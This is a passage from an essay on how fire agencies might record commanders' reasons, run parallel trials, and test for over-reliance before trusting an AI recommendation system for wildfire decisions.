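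The more serious objection is that a commander who knows software is recording her will choose the option that is easiest to defend. Fillmore's interviews with WFDSS users suggest the fear is real. Commanders could also treat giving a reason as a formality and enter "Followed system recommendation" every time because it is safe, which would be useless to anyone trying to learn from the record.

Leaving out her reason would make this worse, though. Most AI systems keep some kind of log for their developers. If that log shows that the commander refused the system's recommendation of the ridge but omits the lookout's 28 mph reading, it can be used against her without showing why she refused. An agency that cannot record a commander's reasons should think hard before it records the system's recommendations.

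The agency can also remove the incentive to agree with the AI. It should ask the commander for a reason whether she accepts or rejects the advice, unlike the current rule for choosing a management team. Reviewers should look at a random sample of decisions that turned out well, including some where the commander accepted bad advice. If they open the record only after a disaster, commanders will quickly learn that it is used to assign blame.

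These measures would not remove the fear entirely. A recording that helps a safety review may also help a prosecutor, and an agency cannot promise that a court will never ask for it. The agency can tell commanders this before the season, rather than calling the record a learning tool and letting them find out later. How much recording changes people's choices is unknown, but an agency could study this by comparing similar simulated fires with and without recording.

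### Running the system before anyone relies on it

TracPlus proposes running a system alongside commanders before relying on it. This follows the practice in aviation, where engineers compared new automation with existing performance before giving it authority. Howard also told Congress that agencies may hesitate to adopt models without more evidence that they work, and that testing should include real operations.

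The commander has to make her choice before she sees the system's recommendation, because otherwise the trial would measure how persuasive the advice is. The Forest Service's 2026 pilot of FireCon would be a good place to try this, if managers marked where they would fight the fire before opening the day's map.

Suppose an agency collects 200 decisions in this way, with these results:

| | Decisions | Commander's plan failed | Failure rate |
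|---|---|---|---|
| System agreed with the commander | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| System disagreed | 40 | 14 | 35% |

The trial establishes that disagreement between the system and the commander is a warning, but not that the system was right in the 14 failures where they disagreed. The crews never tried the system's plans, and the disagreements may have occurred mostly on difficult fires, where any plan was likely to fail. An agency could use the system only as a warning, prompting the commander to call a lookout whenever the system's hidden choice differed from hers, without ever recommending a line.

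Some of the system's other claims are much easier to check. If it predicts that the fire will reach the creek at 3:15, a lookout can see whether it does, whichever line the commander chose. If it predicts that crews will finish at 3:30, someone can write down when they finish. The trial would also show how often weather feeds fail, how often advice expires before anyone can act on it, and how often the explanation omits something the commander considered decisive. A system that does badly on these checks is not ready to make recommendations.

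A quiet summer would leave the most dangerous conditions almost untested. If only 3% of decisions involve strong gusts, 200 decisions would include about six. Even if the system made no mistakes in them, its true error rate in strong wind could plausibly be as high as 39%. Even if the system did well overall, the agency should restrict it to moderate wind until there are more cases in strong wind. Each major update to the model also weakens the record, because the earlier results came from the old version.

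Hiding the system's advice from the commander during a trial could endanger lives. If the system predicted that the fire would cut off a crew and she had not noticed, nobody could justify withholding that warning for the sake of a clean experiment. Someone away from the fire should watch the output, with authority to pass on any warning of a threat to life. The trial would lose little by no longer counting those cases as independent decisions.

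A parallel trial cannot measure over-reliance, because nobody in it relies on the system. A commander may do very well while she makes every choice herself, then stop checking the advice once it arrives before she has decided. Before anyone used the system on a real fire, the agency would also need to test commanders on simulated fires in which some of the advice is wrong, and it would have to repeat those tests. TracPlus notes that using a system and keeping the judgment to override it are different skills, and that airlines responded by making pilots practise flying by hand. For a fire commander, the equivalent would be a few simulated fires each year with the recommendation switched off.
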